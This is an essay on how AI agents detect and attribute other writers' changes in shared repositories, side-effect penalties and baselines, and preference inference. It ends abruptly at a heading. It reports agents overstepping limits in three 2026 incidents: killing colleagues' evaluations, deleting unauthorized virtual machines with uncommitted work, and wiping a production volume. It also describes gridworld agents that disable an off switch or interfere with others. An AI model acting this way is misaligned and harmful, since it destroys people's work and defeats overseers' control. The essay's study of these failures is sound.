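# Whether AI agents track their users' state and tell their own changes from others' in shared environments

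## Shared state, principals and writers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing one action after another, such as opening a file, running a command, editing text or checking the results. Agents now work in code repositories, on servers and in documents that people and other agents keep changing while they work. An agent that loses track of those changes, or mistakes them for its own, can destroy work that nobody asked it to touch.

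For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing login test. The agent reads the project's files, including `config.py`, which sets the session length to 30 minutes. The developer has the same folder open in her editor and is working on a different bug that appears only when a session expires. To avoid waiting half an hour for each attempt, she changes the 30 to 5 and saves the file without mentioning it. When the agent next runs the tests, another test fails because it expects 30-minute sessions, and the agent finds a line in `config.py` that it did not write.

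The developer is the agent's *principal*, a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should weigh. An agent may have several principals, for instance if the developer's employer also sets rules for it. *Shared state* is anything that more than one party can change, such as files, data, running jobs and settings, and a *writer* is any person, agent or program that changes it. The developer is both a principal and a writer, but some parties have only one of these roles. A second agent in the same folder is only a writer, as is a formatting tool that re-indents each file on saving. A team lead who sets the task and never opens the repository is a principal but not a writer.

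*User state* covers what the user has done, is doing, knows, believes and wants, so far as it bears on the task. Here it includes the edit, the bug hunt behind it, and probably her belief that a login task will leave her settings alone. If the agent puts the 30 back, she loses one number and perhaps ten minutes to confusion, but if it restores the whole file after she has written two hundred lines there, she loses an afternoon's work. Both are *collateral damage*, which is harm to work or resources that the task did not require the agent to touch.

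The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, runs its actions and shows it the results. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, describes a loop in which the software calls the model, carries out the file reads, edits and tool calls in the model's output, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels. A *rollout* is one complete run of an agent on a task, in training or in testing. During the loop, the model has no continuous view of the folder, only what earlier steps returned. Once the developer saves her 5, the agent's copy of `config.py` is a *stale read*, a view of a file that another writer has changed since the agent read it. The bare loop has no step that would reveal this.

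Git, the version-control system most software projects use, keeps a history of *commits*, each a saved snapshot of the files with an author, a date and a message. The *working tree* is the current files on disk, and an *uncommitted edit* is a change to those files that hasn't been saved in a commit, like the developer's 5. A *reset* moves the project back to a chosen commit, and a "hard" reset also overwrites the working tree, including any uncommitted edits.

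Git usually has no copy of an uncommitted edit, so it can't restore one that is overwritten. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user describes searching git's logs and lost objects, the editor's history and the backups, and finding nothing useful. This is a single account, but anyone who works for weeks without committing runs the same risk.

Overlap between writers is common, at least among coding agents. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge a set of commits into a project) from coding agents. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's, and 40.2% of the repositories had such overlaps. Pull requests normally live on separate branches, so these figures measure opportunities for conflict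 and are weak evidence about two writers in one working tree. In a sample of pairs that the paper replayed, 119 of 601 pairs from the same agent had textual conflicts, compared with 48 of 115 pairs from different agents. The difference is smaller and statistically doubtful (p = 0.078) within repositories, and the paper draws no conclusion about mixing agents from different vendors.

### The next state depends on every writer

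The standard model for several parties acting on one world is the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Its core, for an agent and $n$ other writers, is one line:

$$s' \sim T(s, a_{\text{agent}}, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and $T$ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given all the actions. In the scene, $s$ is the working tree, $a_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's action at that moment, $a_1$ is the developer's edit, and $a_2$ might be the formatting tool doing nothing, which also counts as an action.

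An agent can avoid thinking about the others by averaging over them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field in which programs learn from trial and reward, gives the form that the transition function then takes from one agent's point of view:

$$T_{\text{agent}}(s' \mid s, a_{\text{agent}}) = \sum_{a_1, \ldots, a_n} T(s' \mid s, a_{\text{agent}}, a_1, \ldots, a_n) \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

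The term $\pi_j$ is writer $j$'s policy, which gives the probability of each of that writer's actions in state $s$. The sum covers every action the other writers might take, weighted by its probability. The result is a model with a single actor, in which the other writers' actions appear only as random changes in the environment.

Such a model can still predict accurately. In an invented example, between two looks at `config.py`, the developer changes the session line with probability 0.08 and a second agent makes the same change with probability 0.02. The averaged model correctly puts the chance of finding the line changed at a little under one in ten. If the two probabilities were swapped, the averaged function would be the same, but the likely author of a change would be the second agent instead of the developer. Nobody can recover the author from $T_{\text{agent}}$, because the sum discards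 that information.

Averaging also loses the reason for the change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. A firm would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices, whereas a rock that happens to fit a pipe goes on blocking it whatever happens to the pipe. Averaging treats the developer as something like the rock, because it records only that fives occur in `config.py` at a certain rate. But she typed the 5 because short sessions expose her bug, and if she had known that a test depended on the line, she might have warned the agent or worked on a copy. The formatting tool is more like the paper's thermostat example. It will not adapt by itself, but its makers would have built it differently for a different world, so the question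 of why it changed a file is really about the person who configured it.

Whether the agent may undo the change depends on who the principals are and what they want. Even the full function $T$, with every writer listed, gives only the consequences of putting the 30 back, so an agent needs an account of principals as well as a list of writers.

The shortcut of treating other parties as part of the environment can still be reasonable. Researchers call a program that takes it an independent learner. The approach is sound if the other parties never change their policies, since they are then effectively part of the environment, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. If they keep learning, the environment keeps changing, and independent learners may fail to converge, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey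 of theory and algorithms. The survey adds that they often perform satisfactorily in practice, and *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that they scale well to many agents. But performance here means reward on the agent's own task, so a coding agent could get full marks on the login test after wiping out the developer's edit, unless the score also accounted for her edit.

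Even an agent that tries to work out who made each change may not observe enough to do so. In the partially observed version of the game, each party receives only an observation of the state, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes that this observation may or may not contain information about the others' actions. A text file contains only its current text, with no record of who wrote each line, and Git records authors only for committed lines.

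The agent's own past actions need separate treatment too, for a reason that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work out with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right one, and a model learns from records of the expert. From those records it correctly learns that the opened box is the prize box: if $\theta$ is the prize's location and $a$ the box chosen, then $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$. Now let the model choose for itself without knowing $\theta$. It picks a box at random, and if it treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain of the prize. The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, which carries no news about where the prize was:

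$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. They compare the remedy to the way the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each motor signal, which may explain why people cannot tickle themselves.

An agent has many chances to make the same kind of mistake in a repository. Suppose it writes a comment that sessions must last 30 minutes, and an hour later reads the comment as the developer's own rule. It now treats its own comment as evidence against her value of 5. *Provenance*, the record of which writer made a change, when and on what basis, would protect the agent from this mistake. A common substitute is to compare the present state with a *baseline*, an earlier state used to decide what the agent has changed. But if the baseline is the last commit, the comparison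 doesn't distinguish the agent's edits from the developer's.

### Detection, attribution, interpretation, restraint

People who share documents faced this problem long before software agents did. *A Framework for Asynchronous Change Awareness in Collaboratively-Constructed Documents* (Tam and Greenberg, 2004) lists the questions a person needs answered when returning to shared work. The first is whether anything has changed since they last looked, and the rest are where, who, what, how, when and why. Three of these questions correspond to abilities that an agent needs. *Detection* is noticing that state changed, *attribution* is knowing which writer changed it, and *interpretation* is understanding why. The list doesn't include *restraint*, which is acting accordingly, because it covers the information people need and leaves them to decide what to do with it.

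Each ability can fail while the others work. Suppose the agent would have respected the developer's edit if it had noticed it, but it adds a line for the login fix to its old copy of `config.py` and saves the whole file. This overwrites the developer's edit and restores the 30, though only detection failed. Rereading the repository is at best a partial fix. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) describes how the different views of a repository that an agent queries may not all update at the same time after an edit. The agent can then get a mix of old and new information that seems current because its most visible parts already reflect the edit.

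People also miss small changes in large documents. Tam and Greenberg describe how the planning office in Canmore, Canada, approved a revised subdivision plan without noticing that the developers had added a gate across the main entrance, even though the developers had told a staff member about it. The office discovered the gate only after it was built.

In another version, the agent sees the 5, mistakes it for a leftover from one of its own experiments, and deletes it. It would never have knowingly removed a user's edit, but it was wrong about who had written the 5. One common defence is attribution by elimination, in which the agent assumes that the user made any change it did not make itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) includes instructions that forbid Codex to revert existing changes it did not make, unless the user explicitly requests it, "since these changes were made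 by the user". With one agent and one user, that inference is nearly right (the formatting tool is an exception), but it fails once a second agent is at work. *Agent rules for git*, by the developer steipete (2025), keeps the prohibition without relying on the inference. It allows an agent to revert a file only when the change is its own or someone explicitly asks for it, because other agents are often editing nearby files.

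An agent can misinterpret an edit even when it knows what changed and who changed it. Suppose it knows that the developer changed the session length from 30 minutes to 5. It concludes that she has decided on shorter sessions and rewrites the failing test to expect five minutes. The next day she changes the value back to 30, and the test breaks. The file looks the same whether she meant the change to be temporary, meant it to be permanent or typed the 5 by mistake, but the agent can ask her which it was in one message.

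An agent can get all of this right and still fail to show restraint, running a hard reset because a clean working tree is the quickest way to a passing test. It can also show restraint with hardly any interpretation, if it follows a blanket rule never to touch what it did not write. That rule would have saved the 5, but the agent would have to stop and ask whenever the task required changing someone else's line.

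### What the agent does, what the model represents, what the harness records

If the agent leaves the 5 unchanged, an onlooker will probably say that it "knew" the developer made the edit. That can mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others: the agent behaves as if it could tell the writers apart, the model internally represents who wrote what, or the harness records who wrote what and gives the model that information.

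Evidence about behaviour comes from transcripts and experiments. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which a user changes the code during the agent's task, labels whether the agent then counteracts the edit, follows it, or commits to neither. These labels record what happened to the edit but not why. The agent may have left the 5 in place because it recognised the edit as the developer's, because a prompt forbade reverting anything, or because it never reopened the file.

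The definition by Kenton and colleagues suggests a sharper experiment, which would keep the edit identical, vary only who made it (the user, another agent, or the agent itself), and test whether the agent's response changes. The agent must have some way to learn who made the edit. Otherwise, an unchanged response would show only that the agent lacked this information.

Claims about internal representation need evidence from inside the network. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations which writer produced a given line, in cases where the wording doesn't reveal the writer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations. To show that the model uses it, the researcher has to alter those activations and check that the agent's treatment of the line changes as a result. A statement in the transcript such as "this looks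 like the user's edit" isn't enough, because it is also part of the agent's behaviour.

A harness's code and logs show what it records about changes. *Fix stale edits*, a change to the code editor Zed, makes the editing tool reject an edit and tell the agent to reread the file if the file's modification time has changed since the agent last read it. This check doesn't identify who changed the file, and Zed's programmers treat any difference in the timestamp as a modification, even though a changed system clock can also cause one. Other harnesses record more. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, which tracks the version of every file that each agent in a team has read. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents CLEO, a design assistant with separate modules for detecting the user's changes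 and for distinguishing them from the agent's own.

A harness can also restrain the agent, but its limits may not match who owns what. In the "workspace-write" mode that OpenAI describes for Codex, the agent may edit files in its working directory without approval, including the developer's `config.py`. When approvals are on request, the model should, under the guide, ask before running a potentially destructive command that the user did not request, such as a reset. But it needs no approval to save an old copy over her 5, because that is an ordinary file edit.

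Rerunning the same task with the harness's record switched off can show how much of an agent's good conduct comes from the harness. This test is useful even when the harness works well, because a check built into the editing tool may not cover a shell command that writes to the same file.

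## The conveyor-belt gridworlds: penalising change without asking who caused it

An agent rewarded only for its task has no reason to preserve anything the reward leaves out, and nobody can list everything in a kitchen or a repository that should stay unchanged. One remedy is to penalise the agent for changing anything. This works acceptably when nobody else changes anything. When others also change the environment, the penalty can make matters worse. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how, using small simulated worlds.

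The authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their gridworlds are rooms of a few squares in which the agent moves one square per step or stays put. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square. Stepping on the dish's square would knock the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal just as fast without doing so. In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off the belt.

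A side-effect penalty changes what the agent earns at each step to

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The formula has no term for who made a change, so the penalty for a changed object is the same whoever changed it, unless the baseline contains the same change. Only the choice of baseline can therefore separate the agent's changes from other people's.

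### One belt, three baselines

In this example, the dish and the vase are on the same belt. The numbers are invented, and the measure is cruder than the paper's. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off. Each object ends up either whole or gone (eaten or broken), and $d$ is the number of objects that differ from the baseline. $\beta$ is 10. The agent receives the penalty once, after the belt has run out.

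Suppose the baseline is the *starting state*, in which both objects are whole. If the agent rescues the vase but leaves the dish on the belt, the diner eats the dish. One object then differs from the baseline, so the agent loses 10 and ends with 50 − 10 = 40. If it also takes the dish off the belt, nothing differs and it keeps all 50. The agent therefore scores highest by taking the diner's food away, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

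The *inaction baseline* is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, with the dish eaten and the vase broken. The agent now has no reason to touch the dish, since taking it would incur a 10-point penalty. But rescuing the vase also counts as a deviation, which again leaves the agent with 40 points. It can keep all 50 by collecting them and then putting the vase back on the belt. The vase then breaks, so everything matches the baseline. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent cancels the effects of its own finished task.

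The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which the paper adapts from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Neither object has reached the end of the belt when the agent acts, so the comparison has to run forward in time. In one simulation the agent acts now and then stays idle, and in the other it is idle from now on. Rescuing the vase leaves it whole when idling would have left it broken, so the agent receives a penalty of 10. After the rescue, idling would leave the vase whole, so putting it back on the belt would add another penalty of 10. Taking the dish would also bring a penalty of 10, while staying put brings none.

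| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue the vase, leave the dish | 40 | 40 | **40** |
| Rescue the vase and take the dish | **50** | 30 | 30 |
| Rescue the vase, then put it back | 30 | **50** | 30 |

The bold figures mark the plan that earns the most under each baseline. In the paper, the agent is penalised at every step, which makes the sums larger, but the same plans score highest if the episode runs long enough after the belt has emptied. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised once for each effect, at the time it causes the effect. The diner's meal appears in both simulations and cancels out. Subtracting one simulation from the other attributes to the agent only what would not have happened anyway.

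Counting objects presupposes a list of the objects that matter, and the penalty was supposed to make such a list unnecessary. The paper's own measure, *relative reachability*, counts how much harder each possible state $z$ is to reach from the actual state $x$ than from the baseline $b$, and averages the result over all $n$ states:

$$d(x; b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z} \max\big(0,\ R(b; z) - R(x; z)\big)$$

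In the simplest version, $R(x; z)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $z$ and 0 if it can't. A room with two vases has four states: both whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken the left vase, it can reach only two, so the deviation from the untouched room is 2/4. Breaking both leaves one reachable state and a deviation of 3/4. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum of 1 whether one vase is broken or both, so breaking the second vase adds no penalty.

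Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations with tabular Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how good each action is in each state and stores the values in a table. They scaled the results so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted behaviour. On the Sushi belt, relative reachability scored 0 with the starting state as baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. On the Vase belt, discounted relative reachability, which also counts delays in reaching a state, scored 0 with the inaction baseline, while the stepwise baseline did well. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the Sushi belt and 0.98 on the Vase belt, so the penalty caused most of the unwanted behaviour in these worlds. The unpenalised agent failed in a third world, where the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.

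The researchers chose the weight $\beta$ separately for each penalty and each world, from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a performance score hidden from the agent. This makes the failures stronger evidence against the penalties, since none of the eight weights prevented them. The successes are less convincing, because a designer who already had such a score would hardly need the penalty.

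Some combinations also passed for reasons that would not carry over to other environments. On the Sushi belt, the agent can never return to the starting state, so the crude measure is always at its maximum. It therefore works like a fixed penalty for moving, as the Alignment Forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains, and the agent leaves the dish alone because the penalty has no influence on its choice. In another test, which used an off switch, agents with the inaction baseline and a version of relative reachability that penalised only losses of options disabled the switch. Those penalised for any difference mostly left it alone. A penalty that protects the diner's dish can therefore still lead an agent to block a principal who wants to stop it.

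### Predicting what the others would have done

On the belt, "what would have happened anyway" is easy to compute, and the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of the consequences of doing nothing. In a shared folder, the same calculation needs a model of every other writer. If $T$ is again the transition function and $\pi_j$ the policy of writer $j$, the inaction baseline develops as

$$s'_{t+1} \sim T(s'_t, \text{noop}, a'_1, \ldots, a'_n), \qquad a'_j \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid s'_t)$$

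where "noop" is the action of doing nothing. The other writers' actions carry a prime because they respond to $s'_t$, a state that never occurred. The diner eats whatever arrives and pays no attention to the agent, but the developer from the login example would notice if the agent did nothing. She might fix the failing test herself or hand it to a second agent, which would then edit `config.py` in its own way. So the right baseline is probably not today's folder minus the agent's edits. It is a folder with somebody else's login fix in it, and the agent has no record of such a folder, because it has only seen how she behaves while it is at work.

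Chance makes this harder. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a room that a person may enter, with a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and in the other 90% it should not break the vase itself. Suppose the agent is penalised by comparing a broken vase with the average of what might have happened. The vase survives in nine out of ten possible histories, so the agent is penalised for 0.9 of a vase whoever broke it, since the room looks the same either way. To tell the cases apart, the agent must know which history it is in, and the paper says it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulator. A record of who knocked over the vase would supply that information, which is one reason provenance matters even when the penalty isn't defined by who made a change.

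Doing nothing may also be a poor standard. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a driving agent measured against inaction isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) list unsafe inaction among the problems of the inaction baseline, along with offsetting and chaotic dynamics, where a tiny early difference grows until the histories with and without the agent's action hardly resemble each other. This can also happen in software projects, where an agent's renaming of one function on Monday can change everyone's edits on Friday.

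Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper found a flaw even in the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent opens the door of a house to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for this predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline treats the broken vase as the default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. If the baseline is instead the state had the agent never acted, the vase is still whole in the comparison and the agent has a reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends going back to that baseline. Flo's summary in the Alignment Newsletter describes the choice as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset.

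Whether an agent should cancel an effect depends on whether the effect was the purpose of the task. A coding agent that stops a database to run a test should restart it afterwards, but it should not remove the login fix it was asked to make once it has collected its reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to make this distinction. If the agent earns reward for as long as the vase is off the belt, and not just for lifting it off, it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

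### Future tasks and other people's prospects

The same 2020 paper derives the penalty from the simpler idea that side effects matter because somebody may later want to do something else in the same place. The agent gets a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each task is to reach some goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. If the agent could reach a goal in $N$ steps, that task contributes $\gamma^N$ to the bonus, with $\gamma$ a little below 1.

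On its own this bonus leads straight back to interference. Some future tasks involve the dish, so the agent saves it from the diner. The remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. In a world without chance, the real agent gets credit for a task only up to what the reference agent could achieve:

$$V_i(s_t, s'_t) = \min\big(V_i(s_t),\ V_i(s'_t)\big)$$

Suppose the agent has saved the dish and could complete a dish task in two steps, which is worth 0.81 with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the reference agent's world, the diner has already eaten the dish, so the task is worth 0. The minimum of the two values is therefore 0, and the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. In the experiments, the agent interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the values instead of an exact table, the rates were 0.64 and 0.05.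 The authors prove that the corrected bonus gives no incentive to interfere, but only in deterministic environments, and they take the reference agent's default behaviour as given.

These future tasks are all the agent's own. An agent that locked the developer out of her folder could still do everything there that it could do before, and it would lose no bonus. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's prospects with other people's. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives its own reward plus

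$$\gamma \cdot \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

where each $V$ is a guess at how well others can do from that state, $P(V)$ is the probability that the guess is right, and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient". A variant for parties who act at the same time uses their rewards during the task.

In their main test of that variant, two agents each need to build a box in a factory with only one key. The second agent follows a fixed rule and waits at the key's place if the key is missing. When the weight $\alpha_2$ is close to zero, the first agent doesn't return the key, and it ends on −24 points while the second ends on −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by 90, to −25 and −33. Any weight above 1/90 makes this worthwhile, so the first agent learns to leave the key usable without needing a baseline. Above a weight of 1, it lets the second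 agent go first and the two scores swap.

Giving more weight to others' interests is not always better, though. In another of their worlds, Alice loses 20 points if the agent walks through her garden. An agent with a weight of 1 on her interests takes the longer way round. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third party, Bob, to take the longer way too. The reward needs a weight for each party, so somebody has to decide whose interests count and how much. The agent also still needs a model of the others, because it has to know what each of them wants. Alamdari and colleagues assume that it knows this, and they have the others follow fixed policies. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, a later paper by the same group (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), applies the idea to a robot chef in a student kitchen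 that should not finish the milk if others may want some. It restates the earlier method and reports no new experiments.

### The present state as evidence of what people want

An agent can infer some of people's preferences from the state of the place they live in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of Alice, who sends a robot to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

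Their algorithm makes this exact by considering every history $\tau$ that could have ended in the observed state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for what Alice values, and the algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that makes the present state most probable. To use invented numbers, suppose the odds are even at first that Alice cares about the vase, and that a careless Alice would break it on half of her trips. A careless Alice would leave it whole after five trips with probability 1/32, so if the vase is still whole, the odds that she cares are 32 to 1. If her trips never took her near the vase, its survival is no evidence that she cares. Shah and colleagues also built this case, and their robot broke the vase. When they gave the robot less information about where Alice had started, its inference included routes that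 passed the vase, and it avoided breaking it.

The same reasoning can lead to different conclusions about the same object. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and can infer that people have avoided the carpet on purpose. In Shah and colleagues' room, the carpets don't retain marks, so the robot learns almost nothing about them.

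In one of their experiments, which bears directly on other people's changes, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalised for any deviation from the starting state breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that infers Alice's values leaves the train running. It gives no weight to the train's position, because the position doesn't help explain how the room came to look as it does. Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to cause interference in changing environments because it starts from the initial state. The train result is evidence against that in one case, but a train that only moves is an easier test than a dish somebody is about to eat.

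This argument is a better reason for restraint than a general dislike of change. The developer typed the 5 in `config.py`, presumably for a purpose, and an agent that doesn't know the purpose should assume there was one. The argument also explains why a long-standing arrangement deserves more caution than a new one. The more chances people had to change something and didn't, the stronger the evidence that they want it as it is. A two-minute-old edit has little of that history, although the act of making it is also evidence of what someone wants.

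It works less well as a guide to what the agent should do next. In another experiment, the robot saw two apples in a basket and began to harvest apples without being told to, and Shah and colleagues doubt that this initiative is desirable. In another, one of two batteries was gone and the toy train was running. The robot concluded both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because it could hardly tell the two apart from the evidence. An agent that reads the 5 as a decision in favour of short sessions similarly infers too much from the evidence.

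The method also assumes that the robot knows how the world works and that one person shaped it. The paper notes that without such knowledge it is hard to tell whether a person produced some feature of the room. A repository has many authors, some of them agents, and a model that includes only Alice would treat a test file left behind by another agent as something she wanted. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced several of the hand-built parts with learned ones and recovered fairly good behaviour in simulated robots from a few observed states. It too acknowledges that the state of the environment cannot completely replace other information about the reward.

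### From gridworlds to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model. Their agents learned by maximising a reward that explicitly contained the penalty or inferred preference, so the results show which behaviour is rewarded under a given baseline. They don't show how often a coding agent will revert a user's edit, since that agent may never have trained under a similar penalty.

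The gridworld results apply wherever a developer builds a penalty for any change from the starting state into training, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a developer of coding agents scores each rollout partly on whether all files outside the task match a snapshot taken at the start. If a simulated user edits one of those files halfway through, the agent gets the best score by restoring the old version. As in the Sushi gridworld, the agent would learn to interfere from a check meant to prevent collateral damage. The stepwise baseline would fix the score, provided the training environment can replay the user's edits without the agent's.

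The gridworlds are also easier than a repository because the agent sees the whole room at every step. It doesn't have to check for changes, and a good baseline can separate its own effects from the others. A language-model agent working from a stale read may overwrite an edit it has never seen, and no choice of baseline in its training would help it at that moment.

When such an agent destroys a user's edit, the theory offers two possible explanations. The agent may be pursuing only its task, in which case it will remove the edit only when it is in the way. Or it may be trying to preserve the starting state, in which case it will restore the old version even when the edit has no bearing on the task. A researcher can distinguish the two by placing the same edit once in the path of the task and once well outside it, and making sure the agent has read it both times.

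## Jobs, machines and data that belonged to someone else: three incidents of 2026

In three incidents from 2026, language-model agents on real systems shut down or deleted jobs, machines or data that their instructions didn't cover. Each agent did this while working on a task, not while restoring a starting state as the agent on the Sushi belt did.

The agent may not have known that anyone depended on what it destroyed, or it may have known and gone ahead. Better information, such as a list of who is running what, would help in the first case but not in the second.

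### A request to stop one evaluation

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the new model, describes an incident on servers that the company's researchers share. One researcher was running an evaluation (a batch of test tasks for a model) that no longer produced useful results, and asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end it. The model took down all similar evaluations, for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. The heading for the incident describes the lost jobs as costly.

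The two-sentence description doesn't include the command, but one common way to cause this kind of damage is to stop jobs by a pattern in their names. Suppose the researcher's job is `eval-math-0412` and the agent stops every job whose name starts with `eval-math`. This stops her colleagues' jobs as well as hers, but a check that her job has ended still succeeds. Stopping her job by its exact name would have left the others running.

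The definitions of the four abilities have to be widened slightly for this incident, because nobody had changed anything without the agent's knowledge. The other evaluations were already there, and attribution means knowing whose they were. If the agent never checked what its command would match, detection failed. If it checked and took all the jobs for the researcher's own, attribution failed. If it saw that some jobs were other people's and proceeded, only restraint failed. The agent had been warned that ending one evaluation could affect others, which is evidence against complete ignorance but doesn't show that it knew this particular command would. Even on the most charitable reading, an agent with such a warning should find out what a command will affect before running it.

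Anthropic classifies the episode as a "reckless" action. It uses the word loosely, for cases where a model appears to ignore common-sense or explicitly stated safety constraints, and generally doesn't mean it to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

### Three virtual machines with the wrong names

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user inside the company authorised its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware), labelled 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked in one namespace (a part of the system with its own set of names) and couldn't find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It killed active processes and force-removed worktrees, which are extra working directories that let a developer have several branches of one repository open at once. It later acknowledged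 that uncommitted work on machine 6 may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

A machine might be missing because it is in another namespace, someone has already deleted it, or the user got its name wrong. In each case the agent should search more widely or ask the user, and none of these explanations is a reason to delete machine 5. The agent detected the mismatch but misinterpreted it, acting as though the user wanted any three machines deleted.

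The agent also had clues that the substitutes were in use, such as active processes. The worktrees may have been another clue, because Git's command for removing a worktree fails if the worktree contains uncommitted changes, unless run with a force option. The published account doesn't show whether the agent saw that error first. If it did, it overrode a direct warning about unsaved work. The account also doesn't establish whether the work on machine 6 was the user's or a colleague's.

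Ignorance is a weaker excuse here than it was for the evaluations. The agent may not have known who was using machine 6, but its instructions named the three machines it was authorised to delete, and it chose others. OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish, combined with reading instructions as allowing anything the user hasn't explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. Nobody had prohibited deleting machines 5, 6 and 7. Under that reading, an agent is free to delete any resource the user didn't think to mention, which is the same gap that side-effect penalties were meant to close.

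The case comes from an automated monitor that searches OpenAI's internal traffic for misaligned behaviour, and the card gives the monitor's summary instead of the transcript. The names and commands in the summary could be checked against a log, but any claim about what the model assumed is the monitor's interpretation.

### A guess about staging

An agent in the code editor Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production volume of the company PocketOS, the storage that held its live data. The agent had guessed that its action would affect only staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try things out and mistakes do little harm. The company later recovered the data, and its founder criticised the infrastructure.

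Of the three incidents, this one is best explained by ignorance. The agent got the attribution wrong, believing that only developers used what it was deleting when customers depended on it. If that belief had been true, the deletion might have harmed nobody.

But a guess is a belief that the agent had some reason to doubt. Suppose it was 95% sure that the volume belonged to staging. Deleting the volume then carried a one-in-twenty chance of destroying a company's live data, while a query to find out which environment the volume belonged to would have taken seconds. In general, checking is worth it whenever

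$$(1 - p) \cdot L > c$$

where $p$ is the agent's confidence that the action is safe, $L$ is the loss if it isn't, and $c$ is the cost of the check. With a large and possibly permanent loss on the left and a few seconds on the right, almost no level of confidence justifies skipping the check. So restraint failed too. The agent was ignorant of the fact and disregarded its own uncertainty about it, and the two explanations turn out to be compatible.

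The founder's criticism concerns the infrastructure, which allowed the agent to delete the production volume. A platform can delay deletions by a day, require human confirmation before production data is deleted, or issue credentials that work only in staging. With staging-only credentials, the same wrong guess would have produced an error message. This is a good argument for better infrastructure, but it doesn't make the agent's guess any better. Neither does the recovery of the data, unless the agent had reason to expect it.

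### What the model represents when it acts destructively

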